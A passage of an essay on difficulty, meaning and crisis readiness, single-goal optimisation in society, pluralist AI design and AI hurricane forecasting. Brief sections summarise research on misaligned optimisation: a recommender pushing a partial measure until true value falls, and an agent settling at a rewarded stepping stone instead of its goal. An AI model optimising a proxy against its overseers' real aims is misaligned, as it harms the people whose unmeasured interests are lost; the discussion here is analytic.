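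Training also has weaknesses. Planners rehearse the emergencies they have thought of, but a real failure can expose a fault that nobody suspected. People in a drill also know they are safe. After a few years without an emergency, a council may cut the budget for drills. These are reasons to let people deal with some small, real disturbances themselves, provided that they can recover and nobody goes hungry.

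We can therefore claim only that people and institutions cope better if they have regularly handled manageable difficulties, and that they may cope worse if someone removes those difficulties and puts nothing in their place. For example, nurses in a town that floods every spring may be good at moving patients upstairs quickly. If the town builds a flood wall, the nurses will slowly lose that ability unless the hospital keeps holding drills.

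## Effort, difficulty and a meaningful life

A hospital that keeps holding drills may be ready for a flood even if no flood ever comes. Some writers would still object to removing every difficulty from people's lives, because they think a life without struggle lacks meaning, however safe it is.

In the 1890s, the American philosopher and psychologist William James spent "a happy week" at Chautauqua Lake in New York State, where thousands of people gathered to study and hear lectures. It was sober, orderly and cheerful, with its own college and everything its visitors needed, but James felt relieved when he left. In "What Makes a Life Significant", a lecture published in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology* (1899), he recalls complaining of "this atrocious harmlessness of all things" and wanting something savage to restore the balance. Chautauqua had the security and order that people were striving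 for, but he found it flat because nobody there seemed to be struggling for anything.

On the train to Buffalo, James saw a workman high on an iron building frame and realised that he had been looking for heroism in the wrong place. Miners, firemen and railway workers needed courage every day. For a while he agreed with the novelist Leo Tolstoy, who found the meaning of life among labouring people, but he came to think this view was one-sided too. He concluded that a significant life combines an ideal with the courage and endurance to pursue it. Having ideals is not enough, because everyone has some, and endurance without an ideal may be only drudgery.

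James was much less hostile to comfort in his conclusion than in his outburst about Chautauqua. He thought that even the visitors there probably had struggles he could not see, and that people would always find new ideals to struggle for, however their outward conditions changed.

### The argument from achievement

The worry behind James's first reaction can be set out as an argument:

1. A meaningful life needs achievement.
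2. Achievement needs real difficulty.
3. So a world that removes difficulty removes achievement, and meaning with it.

The conclusion follows only if no difficulty remains. Pumps and washing machines remove difficulties people would otherwise have to face, but they don't stop anyone from climbing a mountain. The argument therefore also has to show that difficulties people choose cannot replace those they have to face.

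### Whether meaning needs achievement

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank could feel as if they were writing a great novel. Nozick thought we would be reluctant to plug in, which suggests that we want to actually do things, not just feel as if we have.

People answer differently when the question is reversed. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them only that their real life was quite different, about half chose to stay. If people refused the machine only because they valued reality, we would expect nearly all the students to leave. Some of the reluctance Nozick relied on is probably a preference for the life one already has. But about half still wanted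 to leave, so the result weakens his argument without refuting it.

Even a firm refusal to plug into an experience machine would not show that meaning requires achievement. A mother might refuse because she wants to be with her real children, whether or not she ever achieves anything difficult.

Differences between countries also suggest that meaning has other sources. Oishi and Diener's *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014) compared 132 nations using the Gallup World Poll. People in poor nations had a stronger sense of meaning, although they were much less satisfied with their lives than people in wealthy nations. This was partly because they were more religious, which still helped explain the difference after the researchers controlled for education, fertility and individualism.

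A research synthesis, *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* (2023), reports a correlation of −0.33 between nations' average sense of meaning and their average life satisfaction. Yet individuals who see more meaning in their lives tend to be more satisfied. Both can be true if religion helps people cope with misery. Religious people may then be happier than their neighbours, while the most religious countries also have the worst living conditions.

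These figures don't show that hardship creates meaning, because poor and rich nations differ in many ways. If faith accounts for part of the gap, that part does not come from overcoming difficulty. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) adds that strong relationships and religion, which both contribute to a sense of meaning, don't require much money. Faith and family life could also be called achievements, since both take effort, but if everything worthwhile counts as an achievement, premise 1 no longer tells us much. Achievement is more plausibly one important source of meaning among several.

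### What effort adds

Nozick also imagined a "transformation machine" that could turn us into any sort of person we wanted to be. As *Achievement and Enhancement* (2020) explains, he thought people who could use it indefinitely would accomplish everything easily and have "no limits we need to strain against". This machine tests premise 2 better than the experience machine does, because its results would be real. A climber who used it would actually reach the summit, and only the difficulty would be missing.

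Psychologists have found that people value things more when they have worked for them. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that effort is a source of value, even though people and animals usually choose the easier way to the same reward. People value furniture they have assembled themselves more than identical ready-made furniture, and rats value food more after working hard for it.

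One way to describe this is to let effort multiply the value of its result:

value of the result = V + w × effort × V

V is what the result would be worth to a person who got it without effort, and w is how much weight the person gives to effort. If V is 10, w is 0.1 and the effort is 5, the result is worth 15. With the same effort and w, a failure that would have felt like −10 feels like −15. If V is zero, the result is worth nothing however hard the person works, so in this version effort cannot make a pointless thing worthwhile.

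In another version, effort is rewarding in itself, as it seems to be for people who enjoy hard puzzles. Inzlicht and colleagues found more evidence for effort adding value to its results than for people valuing effort itself. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* also suggests that the taste for effort is limited. Its participants strongly preferred an easy task to a harder one, and only some ever chose the harder one, mostly when the possible reward increased.

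These findings only partly support premise 2. They show that people value results more after effort, but not that the results deserve it. Someone who has spent a weekend building a table has a motive to think well of it, even if it wobbles. Self-justification is unlikely to explain the findings in rats, but food may simply seem better to them after something unpleasant, without being any better. The philosophical claim that a difficult achievement really is worth more than an easy one needs its own defence.

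In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) apply the research on effort to AI. They argue that difficulty helps people learn and makes their work feel significant, and that a chatbot can take someone from an idea to a finished product without any real effort. In one study they cite, people wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished prose by AI. But they add that the relationship between effort and meaning seems to follow an inverted U, in which moderate effort adds meaning and excessive effort overwhelms people.

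Washing machines and power steering also save effort, and few people want to give them up. Zohar and colleagues answer this objection by saying that AI targets intellectual and creative work, and that it removes useful friction along with the tedious kind. The first point is weak, because the workman James admired was doing a physical job. The second is better, but it depends on what people do with the effort they save. A woman who lets AI write her reports and spends the evenings learning the cello may have as much worthwhile difficulty in her life as before.

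Zohar and colleagues also think age matters, because people who have already learned to persevere can use AI to save time, whereas young people may miss the experiences that would have taught them perseverance. This fits the evidence that AI help harms skill most when people are still learning.

### Games in a world with nothing left to do

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia where machines meet every need and people have nothing left to do but play games. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but hits it with a club because otherwise there would be no golf. In Suits's utopia, building a house by hand would also be a game, since a machine could supply one at once.

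Suits thought this would be the ideal existence but ended the book with a doubt. His main character foresees that people will decide a life of mere games is not worth living. They will start to persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what purpose people could have in a "solved world". He distinguishes a society where nobody needs a job from one where almost no effort of any kind is necessary. In the second, people would not even need to exercise for their health or study to learn, because a drug could keep them fit and technology could put the knowledge directly into their brains. He thinks such lives could still contain pleasure, rich experience and activities that people do for their own sake. People could also set themselves goals that require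 their own effort, as they do when they play games, or take on purposes that depend on other people and traditions. For example, if a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a machine cannot do it for you.

Bostrom's world is far more extreme than anything people face now. As Scripter (2026) notes in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Bostrom also considers the possibility that new desires, ambitious projects or competition for status could keep people working indefinitely. In an earlier paper, *Meaningful Lives in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Scripter argued that AI cannot take away activities through which people transform themselves. Nobody else can become patient or learn Greek on your behalf. This seems right unless technology can alter people's minds directly, as Bostrom supposes.

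### Whether chosen difficulty is enough

John Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues that people could flourish in a life of games, family and friendship. Danaher accepts that many people enjoy their jobs, but thinks paid work as a system is increasingly insecure, unequal and intrusive. In his view, taking a job usually makes sense for each person, but the overall pattern is bad for most workers. He would therefore welcome the automation of work, provided everyone shared in the wealth.

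Danaher sees a problem with this hope. AI able to replace most jobs would replace more than the unpleasant ones. It might also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, or make them so easy that people's contribution hardly mattered. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he likewise wants to hasten the end of work but warns that automation in the rest of life threatens achievement.

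He answers that achievement does not need an important outcome. He adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game serves no higher purpose and its players know this. The skills, friendships and disappointments inside the game are still real. He also argues that people flourish when they practise a craft for its own sake, and that a life of games would suit craft better because economic pressure distorts it. A furniture maker who did not have to sell anything could spend a month getting one joint right.

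Scripter replies that people cannot simply swap one source of meaning for another, because meaning grows out of the projects and identities they have built over years. A teacher who loses her job after 30 years might take up chess, but chess has no connection with the life she has led. She also lives in a society where most people still respect those who have jobs, so she may see herself as a failure. Scripter limits this argument to the transition. It would have less force for people who grew up in a world where nobody expected to work.

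Danaher's view has a deeper problem that would remain after the transition. A paramedic and someone playing a very realistic paramedic game may have the same skill and try equally hard, but if the player fails, nobody dies. The player faces the same difficulty but lacks the knowledge that someone needed the effort. Danaher's condition that games are trivial rules out that knowledge. Family and friendship would still provide some of it, since a child needs a particular parent, but people would get much less of it from what they do for strangers.

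Effort can also lose its appeal when people know it is unnecessary. Inzlicht and colleagues describe research in which people gave more to charity when fundraising involved a five-mile run instead of a picnic, but were less willing to take part in the strenuous event when there was an obvious effortless way to raise money for the same cause. This applies more to a charity run than to a game or a marathon run for its own sake, because the charity run is partly a means of raising money, while in the others the effort is part of what people want.

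Difficulty that people choose can therefore give them much of what necessary difficulty does, including skill, absorption and pride. It is less likely to make them useful. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* similarly concludes that a life without paid work loses specific sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough.

### Who praises the struggle

People who have been spared the worst of struggle find it easy to praise. James knew this about himself. He described himself as "a professor drawing a full salary" and called his first reaction to Chautauqua the view of a remote spectator. The clergyman Phillips Brooks, whom James quotes in praise of poverty, admitted that such praise could seem "like mere mockery".

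James also quotes Walter Wyckoff, who worked as an unskilled labourer on a demolition site. Wyckoff reported that the men had no pride in the work or sense of achievement. Hunger forced them to sell their labour for whatever the market offered, and if one collapsed, the boss could easily replace him. They had plenty of difficulty, which by Wyckoff's account made their lives "hard, barren, hopeless".

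James thought most of these men lacked an ideal. That is unfair to them, since he also admitted that outsiders can seldom see what other people live for, and a man who digs all day to feed his children arguably has an ideal. Low pay and lack of control probably explain more than a missing ideal does. Wyckoff had joined the labourers by choice, partly to understand their lives, and James thought this gave his toil a heroic significance, so that he got more meaning from the work than the men who needed it. On James's view, then, difficulty can be better when it is chosen than when it is needed, and a society can relieve people of forced labour without making their lives emptier.

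### Whether a loss of meaning would weaken crisis response

Even if removing difficulty did make life less meaningful, it might not make a society worse at handling emergencies. Jackson (2026), a writer on attention and uncertainty, connects the two by arguing that resilience comes from practice with life's errors and frustrations, and that "friction-free AI" encourages the illusion that life can be smooth. Jackson does not test this. No study seems to have compared how people with more and less sense of meaning act in a disaster, so the claim that a loss of meaning would weaken crisis response is a conjecture.

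The conjecture has some appeal because people with a strong sense of purpose might accept more danger or longer rationing. But disaster researchers found that most people start helping when their neighbours are in trouble, and there is no sign that only those with meaningful lives do so. A disaster also creates difficult work that needs doing, which a comfortable life lacks, so someone who has felt useless for years may feel useful as soon as others need rescuing.

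Research on "learned industriousness" supports a narrower link between practice at effort and persistence. In experiments that Inzlicht and colleagues review, students and children who were rewarded for completing demanding tasks later persisted longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones. If AI makes success easy, people may get less of this training, and the trials in which people gave up sooner after AI help are weak evidence for this concern. But people can have a habit of effort without finding their lives meaningful, and the experiments did not test how participants responded to an emergency.

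James ends his lecture with an image from the judge and essayist Fitzjames Stephen that concerns knowledge more than meaning. Stephen imagined ships so steady that passengers would forget they had left land. He thought they would have a pleasant voyage but know less about the ocean than people who had battled it in small boats. In a storm, that ignorance could be fatal even to a passenger with a rich and purposeful life.

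Meaning and crisis capacity are better treated as separate goods, because a society could have one without the other. People in a country of devoted chess players might find life deeply meaningful even if none of them could restart a water pump. Wyckoff's labourers found no meaning in clearing rubble for wages, but they could have done it very well after an earthquake.

Some pursuits serve both goods. Volunteers on a lifeboat crew choose a difficult activity, and many of them presumably enjoy it, but they also know that someone may drown if they do it badly. Their work has serious consequences for other people, which games in Danaher's sense lack. But it has those consequences only while people at sea need the crew. If automated boats carried out every rescue, the volunteers could keep practising in case the boats failed, but they might find it harder to believe that anyone would call them.

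## The case against organising society around a single goal

If a meaningful life and readiness for a crisis are separate goods, a society may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. It could settle all such trade-offs through single-goal optimisation, which means arranging itself to score as high as possible on one measure, such as national income, or on one ranking of every possible outcome from best to worst. Such a ranking can take many things into account.

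Critics have at least four objections, which they often run together:

- People have several basic values that conflict, and no single ranking of them is correct.
- Nobody at the centre of a society knows enough to arrange it well.
- The goal may be mistaken, and a society that serves only that goal may lose the means of finding out.
- A society that fits itself closely to the conditions it expects has little left over for other conditions.

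Each objection could hold even if the others failed. A planner who knew everything would still face conflicts between values, and a society whose members agreed on everything could still run out of hospital beds.

### Conflict between values

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture given at Oxford in 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) wrote that if everyone agreed about the ends of life, only questions of means would remain, and "experts or machines" could settle them. But he thought that people do disagree about ends, and that more knowledge would not resolve the disagreement.

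Berlin's view is a form of value pluralism, which holds that there are several basic values that people cannot fully realise together or reduce to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* summarises the opposite view, monism, as three assumptions, all of which Berlin denied: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers are compatible.

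A conflict between values is different from ignorance of the right answer. If a town council does not know whether a flood will reach a riverside street, a better forecast would solve the problem. But suppose the council knows that anyone who stays has a 5% chance of drowning, and some residents understand this and still refuse to leave. The council must choose between their liberty and their safety, and no forecast can determine how much of one is worth how much of the other. Any choice sacrifices something of value. Berlin accepted that people may be right to give up freedom for equality, but insisted that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed".

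Berlin thought compromise was possible despite such conflicts. In an address reprinted in *The Great Ideas* (2022), he called for trade-offs such as "so much liberty for so much equality". Tutor de Ureta (2019), in *Incompatibility, Incommensurability, and Rationality in Value Pluralism*, reads him as claiming only that people cannot maximise two incompatible ends at once.

A defender of single rankings could answer that every compromise is itself a ranking. If the council lets the residents stay, it has ranked their liberty above a 5% risk of death. Whether this answer works depends on what Berlin meant by calling values "incommensurable". On a moderate reading, values have no common scale, but people can still compare them in a particular case. On a radical reading, people cannot compare them at all, so the choice is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds support for both readings in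 his work. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, defended the moderate one, arguing that two things can be "imprecisely equal", meaning that they are roughly comparable in value, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

A single score cannot represent even imprecise equality. Suppose a close-knit town and a free and lively city are imprecisely equal as places to live, and the town then gets a slightly better library. The town has improved, but it need not be better than the city. If both had scored 80, though, the improved town would score, say, 81 and have to rank above the city. A planner could instead give each place a range of scores, but would often find that no option was best, and somebody would still have to choose.

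### What planners cannot see

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that even a planner with a settled goal would lack the knowledge to pursue it. He accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or whose skill is going to waste. This knowledge is spread among millions of people, and statistics leave much of it out because statisticians have to group together things whose differences may matter for a decision. Hayek concluded that a planner must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

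People on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn it from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing why. He also argued that economic problems arise only because things change, which makes local knowledge especially valuable in a crisis. The boat evacuation of Manhattan, for example, depended on such knowledge.

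Computers can now record far more about local conditions than a planning board could in 1945, which weakens Hayek's argument that central planners cannot gather such knowledge. But some of it still goes unrecorded. An engineer may know how to restart an old pump and never mention it because nobody has asked. Prices also have limits in an emergency because they reflect what people can pay, so a family without money cannot bid for a place on an evacuation boat.

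*Excerpt from Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist James C. Scott, begins with German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Officials valued forests for their timber, so foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, and cleared the undergrowth. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second did much worse, partly because the first had lived off soil that the old forest had built up. The damage took about a century to become clear.

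Scott contrasts this scientific forestry with villagers' practical knowledge of the forest. *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a commentary on his book, quotes his defence of "improvisation in the face of unpredictability". It adds that he objects to planners backed by the power of a modern state, not to science.

Climate change has since set off a huge dieback of German spruce, according to an article by Gabriel Popkin excerpted in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022). One couple's hillside went from neat rows of spruce to brambles in four years. Mixed woods can also die in a drought, so this case alone does not show that planting a single species was the mistake.

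Scott's examples are mostly failures, but planners with one narrow goal have also had great successes, such as the eradication of smallpox by 1980. However, the smallpox campaign was one project in societies that kept pursuing many other goals, which is different from organising a whole society around one goal.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that because planners' knowledge is limited, they should prefer "piecemeal" reform, which tackles the worst present evils a few at a time, to "utopian" reform, which rebuilds a whole society to match a blueprint. If a government changes one rule about schools and results get worse, it can change the rule back. If it transforms the schools, courts and farms together and a famine follows, it will struggle to tell which change caused it. But some reforms cannot work in pieces. Sweden moved all its traffic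 from the left side of the road to the right in one night in 1967, because switching one street at a time would have been dangerous.

### Finding a better goal

A society might also choose the wrong goal. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended "experiments of living", in which people try different ways of life so that everyone can learn which ones are good. In Berlin's summary, Mill thought that without such freedom the truth would not come to light and custom would crush originality.

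Berlin distinguished two of Mill's claims, that coercion is bad in itself and that people need freedom to discover the truth. If liberty were only a means of discovery, a society that had found the best way to live would no longer need it. The claim about discovery is also open to doubt. The Soviet Union allowed few experiments in how to live, yet it produced outstanding mathematicians. Mill's argument is more convincing for discoveries about how to live, because people under a dictatorship cannot find out what living with a free press is like.

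The philosopher Gerald Gaus gave the argument a more exact form in his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. Gaus (2018), in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, restates it with an example. A society must decide how to supply public goods, supply private goods, set incomes and allocate jobs. It can leave each of these to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 81 possible societies. Suppose a democratic socialist gives some of them these scores for justice:

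| | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present society | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| One step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| One step away from it | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| The ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

The step towards the ideal makes society less just, because incomes are still unequal and the rich could use their wealth to control the vote on public goods. The step away improves justice immediately but makes society less like the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". He argues that it becomes almost certain as the number of institutions grows and each one's effects depend more on the others.

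The ideal's score of 100 is also the least reliable number in the table, since nobody has lived in such a society. Gaus expects people to revise their picture of the ideal drastically as they get closer to it, so a society that has sacrificed justice for decades to reach its ideal may find that it was pursuing the wrong one.

People who see the problem differently are often the ones who can spot the mistake, an idea Gaus takes partly from Hong and Page's work on diverse problem solvers. In his example, someone else might think that having a bureaucracy set incomes brings society closer to the same ideal, in which case The Choice would disappear. A society that has silenced or converted everyone who disagrees with its ideal no longer has their help in finding mistakes.

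Gaus admits that people with very different views often dismiss each other as lunatics, but he suggests that ideas can still pass between them through intermediaries. A militant atheist may refuse to listen to an evangelical Christian but listen to a broad-minded secular scientist, who listens to a Catholic scientist, who listens to the evangelical. This is plausible, but an idea could easily get lost or distorted along the way.

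Gaus's argument may favour small improvements over great ones. The philosopher John Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, sums up Gaus's advice as climbing the mountain you are on, because you probably cannot see the highest one from there. A society that always followed this advice could spend centuries making small improvements and miss a much better way of organising itself. But Gaus also compares reform to product development, where a manufacturer has most teams improve the current model and a few try something radical. A society can do the same by letting some people pursue distant ideals without forcing everyone to join them.

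### Efficiency and reserves

Optimising for expected conditions tends to use up reserves, because reserves don't improve results on an ordinary day. For example, a hospital with 100 beds has two free at 98% occupancy, so if ten extra patients arrive after an accident, eight have no bed. At 85% occupancy, it could take all ten. But a manager whose only target was the number of patients treated in a normal year would choose 98%.

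But if patients stay five days on average and enough people are waiting, filling the other 13 beds would let the hospital treat about 950 more people a year. With one such accident a year, keeping the beds empty would be worthwhile only if turning away an emergency patient did about 120 times as much harm as denying someone ordinary treatment. That could be true if the choice were between a ruptured artery and a painful knee. The hospital could also free beds by postponing operations, or send patients to nearby hospitals unless the same emergency had filled them too.

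The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle found a similar pattern in models of designed and evolved systems. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they describe systems that perform very well and withstand the shocks their designers planned for, but are hypersensitive to unexpected shocks and design flaws. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of the internet's servers, which cope well with swings in traffic but badly with bugs in the network software.

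Researchers often illustrate this pattern with forest fires. A hypothetical 100-acre strip of forest has five firebreaks, and a fire burns everything between two breaks. The western half gets 95% of lightning strikes. The owner could put one break in the middle and the other four in the west, move one of those four to the east as a precaution, or space all five evenly. The table shows how many acres an average fire would burn under each layout, both with the expected lightning and if 95% of strikes hit the east instead.

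| Layout | Lightning as expected | Lightning moves east | Largest possible fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four extra breaks in the west | 12 | 48 | 50 |
| Three in the west, one in the east | 13.1 | 24.4 | 25 |
| Evenly spaced | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The layout that best limits fires under the expected lightning is by far the worst if the lightning strikes elsewhere. A layout that allows slightly larger fires in normal times halves the damage from that unexpected change.

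Dividing control can also make a system less fragile. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) models a forest with many owners who each look after their own interests. As the number of owners grew, protection depended less on where lightning usually struck. With an intermediate number of owners, the forest withstood the expected lightning well and was not very fragile when the pattern changed. These models are simple, and real societies can also respond to a first disaster by adding new protections.

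### Optimising an incomplete measure

A goal can also do harm by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that optimises a measure covering only some of them. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they measure only the first two.

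In the example, the true value is the sum of the four attributes, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose the two measured attributes start at 1 each and the two unmeasured ones at 7 each, and that none can fall below zero:

| | Each measured attribute | Each unmeasured attribute | Score on the measure | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
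| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the measure helps at first, because the measured attributes had been neglected. After the midpoint, the score keeps rising, but the true value falls and ends below where it started. Someone who judged the policy by its early results would have approved of it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete measure eventually pushes the true value below any level you name. They assume the following:

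- More of each attribute is always better, and more of each uses up shared resources.
- The machine pushes its measure as high as it can go, and nobody changes the measure.
- For any level of true value, the possible states of the world that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one unmeasured attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.

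The theorem does not show that every target is harmful. A hospital with a crude target for patient numbers would probably stop pursuing it well before disaster, because nurses would resign and voters would complain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss if the machine holds the unmeasured attributes constant, or if they keep updating the measure to include whatever matters most at the time. Updating works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and they can still change its goal.

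### Whether a better goal would answer the critics

A defender of single-goal optimisation can reply that the critics have only described bad goals, and that if resilience, variety and liberty matter, a society should include them in its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agree that better optimisation is good when the goal is complete, but they think specifying a complete goal is impractical, if not impossible.

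This reply largely answers the objection about fragility. The forest's owner can choose the cautious layout by giving more weight to large fires. Newman and Girvan (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, studied designs that avoid total ruin in this way and found them more robust than highly optimised ones. A planner cannot list shocks that nobody has imagined, but general reserves such as spare beds, stored food and trained people help with many of them.

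Adding resilience to the goal is also risky, because resilience is mostly a means to other things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can reach a very valuable goal only rarely, but can stay at a stepping stone towards it indefinitely. Even a slight reward for being at the stepping stone makes it best for the agent to stay there for good. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 once every thousand steps, that averages 0.1 a step, far less than a reward of 5 for every step at the stepping stone. Similarly, a government that scored itself on readiness might keep running drills and neglect the lives it was supposed to protect.

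Hayek objected more to central direction than to having a single goal, so a government could partly answer him by aiming to maximise welfare while leaving most decisions to local people and prices. But it would still need to know how well people's lives were going, and Hayek thought only individuals know how important their different ends are to them.

A government pursuing a single goal could also fund experiments, which would address some of Mill's concern. It might fund unusual schools, for example, and copy those with the best results. But it would judge the results by its existing goal. If that goal was high exam scores, a school that persuaded people to care less about them would look like a failure. To learn from that school, the government would have to let its critics help decide what counts as success.

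The reply is weakest against pluralism, because writing liberty and safety into one formula requires a weight for each, and people disagree about the weights. The formula also treats liberty as an amount to be added up. If jailing one innocent critic would prevent a panic that would lead to five wrongful arrests, a planner who maximised total liberty would jail the critic. The planner could adopt a rule against jailing innocent people, but would then be maximising the score only within limits that no score can override. Most pluralists could accept that arrangement, but it would no longer be single-goal optimisation.

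### The cost of refusing to rank

Refusing to rank goals also harms people. Suppose one government programme saves a life for every £5 million it spends, and another saves a life for every £1 million. Moving £5 million from the first to the second would lose one life and save five. If the government refuses to compare the programmes because each serves a different value, four more people die than necessary, and their deaths are hard to notice because nobody chose them.

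Pluralists can accept this example, because both programmes serve the same value, saving lives. The case is harder if the expensive programme also preserves an ancient language or a religious community's way of life. Even then, a government that won't say how it weighs these things is still weighing them, and its silence makes the decision harder to criticise.

Berlin himself was willing to rank some goals above others. He wrote that a hungry and sick Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine before he needs personal liberty, and needs them more. He also accepted that a government must limit some people's freedom to protect other people's, since "freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering. A society can therefore agree to put famine relief ahead of opera without having to rank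 opera against football.

Another reply is that societies already pursue narrow goals, above all economic growth, and have done well from it. This record supports pursuing a narrow goal within limits set by other values, but it provides little evidence of what would happen without those limits. Growth has paid for hospitals and flood defences, and it makes many other goals easier to reach. However, no country simply maximises it. Governments that want growth also ban child labour and protect parks, and voters can remove those governments from office.

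A single goal may also be useful during a crisis. When a flood is rising, most people agree on what needs doing, and stopping to debate other priorities, such as the arts, would endanger the town. The danger is that leaders may keep the emergency goal after the flood is over.

### AI for people who go on disagreeing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind but writing in a personal capacity, apply a pluralist argument to AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing ... quilt*. They object to what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would end up agreeing on a single ethics. If this were true, developers could try to give AI the values everyone would agree on.

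Leibo and colleagues treat the axiom as optional and doubtful. They cite evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. In their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold diverse societies together without requiring people to share the same values. The title's sewing image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to making a large patchwork quilt.

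They propose four principles for AI. Systems should have detailed information about the setting they work in, communities should be able to shape the norms their systems follow, and systems should keep adapting to feedback. Authority over AI should also be divided among users, developers, platforms and regulators. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps write comedy but not from one that provides technical support, so a single standard would make the comedy assistant too bland or the support assistant too rude.

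The proposal gives weight to the objection about values, which is also a practical objection. Leibo and colleagues warn that imposing one ethics through AI could provoke resistance and destabilise institutions. They point out that even when a goal is as widely shared as preventing human extinction, people must choose who bears the burden and which parts of human life are essential.

Their treatment of facts is less convincing. They largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, and hold that standards of evidence, like other norms, depend on culture. But a river rises at the same speed whatever a community believes, and a town needs one forecast that everyone can use. They accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, which may be enough for a flood warning.

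Letting communities shape their own AI also raises the question of who speaks for a community. A young woman who wants to leave a strict religious group might have an assistant that follows the elders' norms. Leibo and colleagues say that local norms must respect broader constraints. Some shared rules therefore have to take priority over local ones, and people will disagree about the shared rules too.

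Leibo and colleagues think the main danger from powerful AI is that one group or system gains overwhelming power. Dividing authority is a reasonable defence against that, but it may protect a society less well against many AI systems making the same mistake at once. Even if a hundred communities each had an assistant with its own manners and morals, the assistants could all give the same wrong advice in a flood if they ran on the same underlying model.

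## How well AI itself handles crises

A hundred communities could safely share one AI model if it almost never gave wrong advice and kept running through a flood. Premise 4 of the argument is that AI is not this reliable, so in a crisis it does not replace what people have lost by delegating. This premise is false for some tasks, though people who make the argument tend to take it for granted.

### Forecasting storms and floods

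Hurricane forecasting provides the best evidence against premise 4, because forecasters check their results. The US National Hurricane Center predicts the path of every Atlantic storm every six hours, then compares each forecast with where the storm went. In 2025 it used AI models in live operations for the first time. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with those of several computer models, including one from Google DeepMind. The table gives the average distance in kilometres between the forecast and actual positions of Atlantic storms in 2025.

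| Hours ahead | DeepMind's AI model | Official forecast | Main US physics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 49 | 58 | 85 |
| 48 | 77 | 91 | 146 |
| 72 | 123 | 151 | 238 |
| 96 | 207 | 211 | 410 |
| 120 | 321 | 312 | 671 |

DeepMind's 48-hour hurricane track forecasts were about as accurate as the official 36-hour ones, so a coastal town using them could have had 12 more hours to prepare. At five days, DeepMind's model had no advantage in the Atlantic, but its average error in the eastern Pacific was 22% smaller than the official one. Those five-day averages cover only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model was again more accurate than the official track forecasts in both oceans by early September that year.

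Forecasters consult many computer models and in 2025 could consult DeepMind's, so that year's official forecasts do not show what people can do without AI. The official record from 2020 to 2024 is a better guide. The average error of three-day forecasts was 166 km in those years and 158 km in 2025. Storms differ from year to year, but the small difference suggests that losing the AI would set forecasters back only a little. They still make their own forecasts every day and have the physics models, so they remain a strong fallback.

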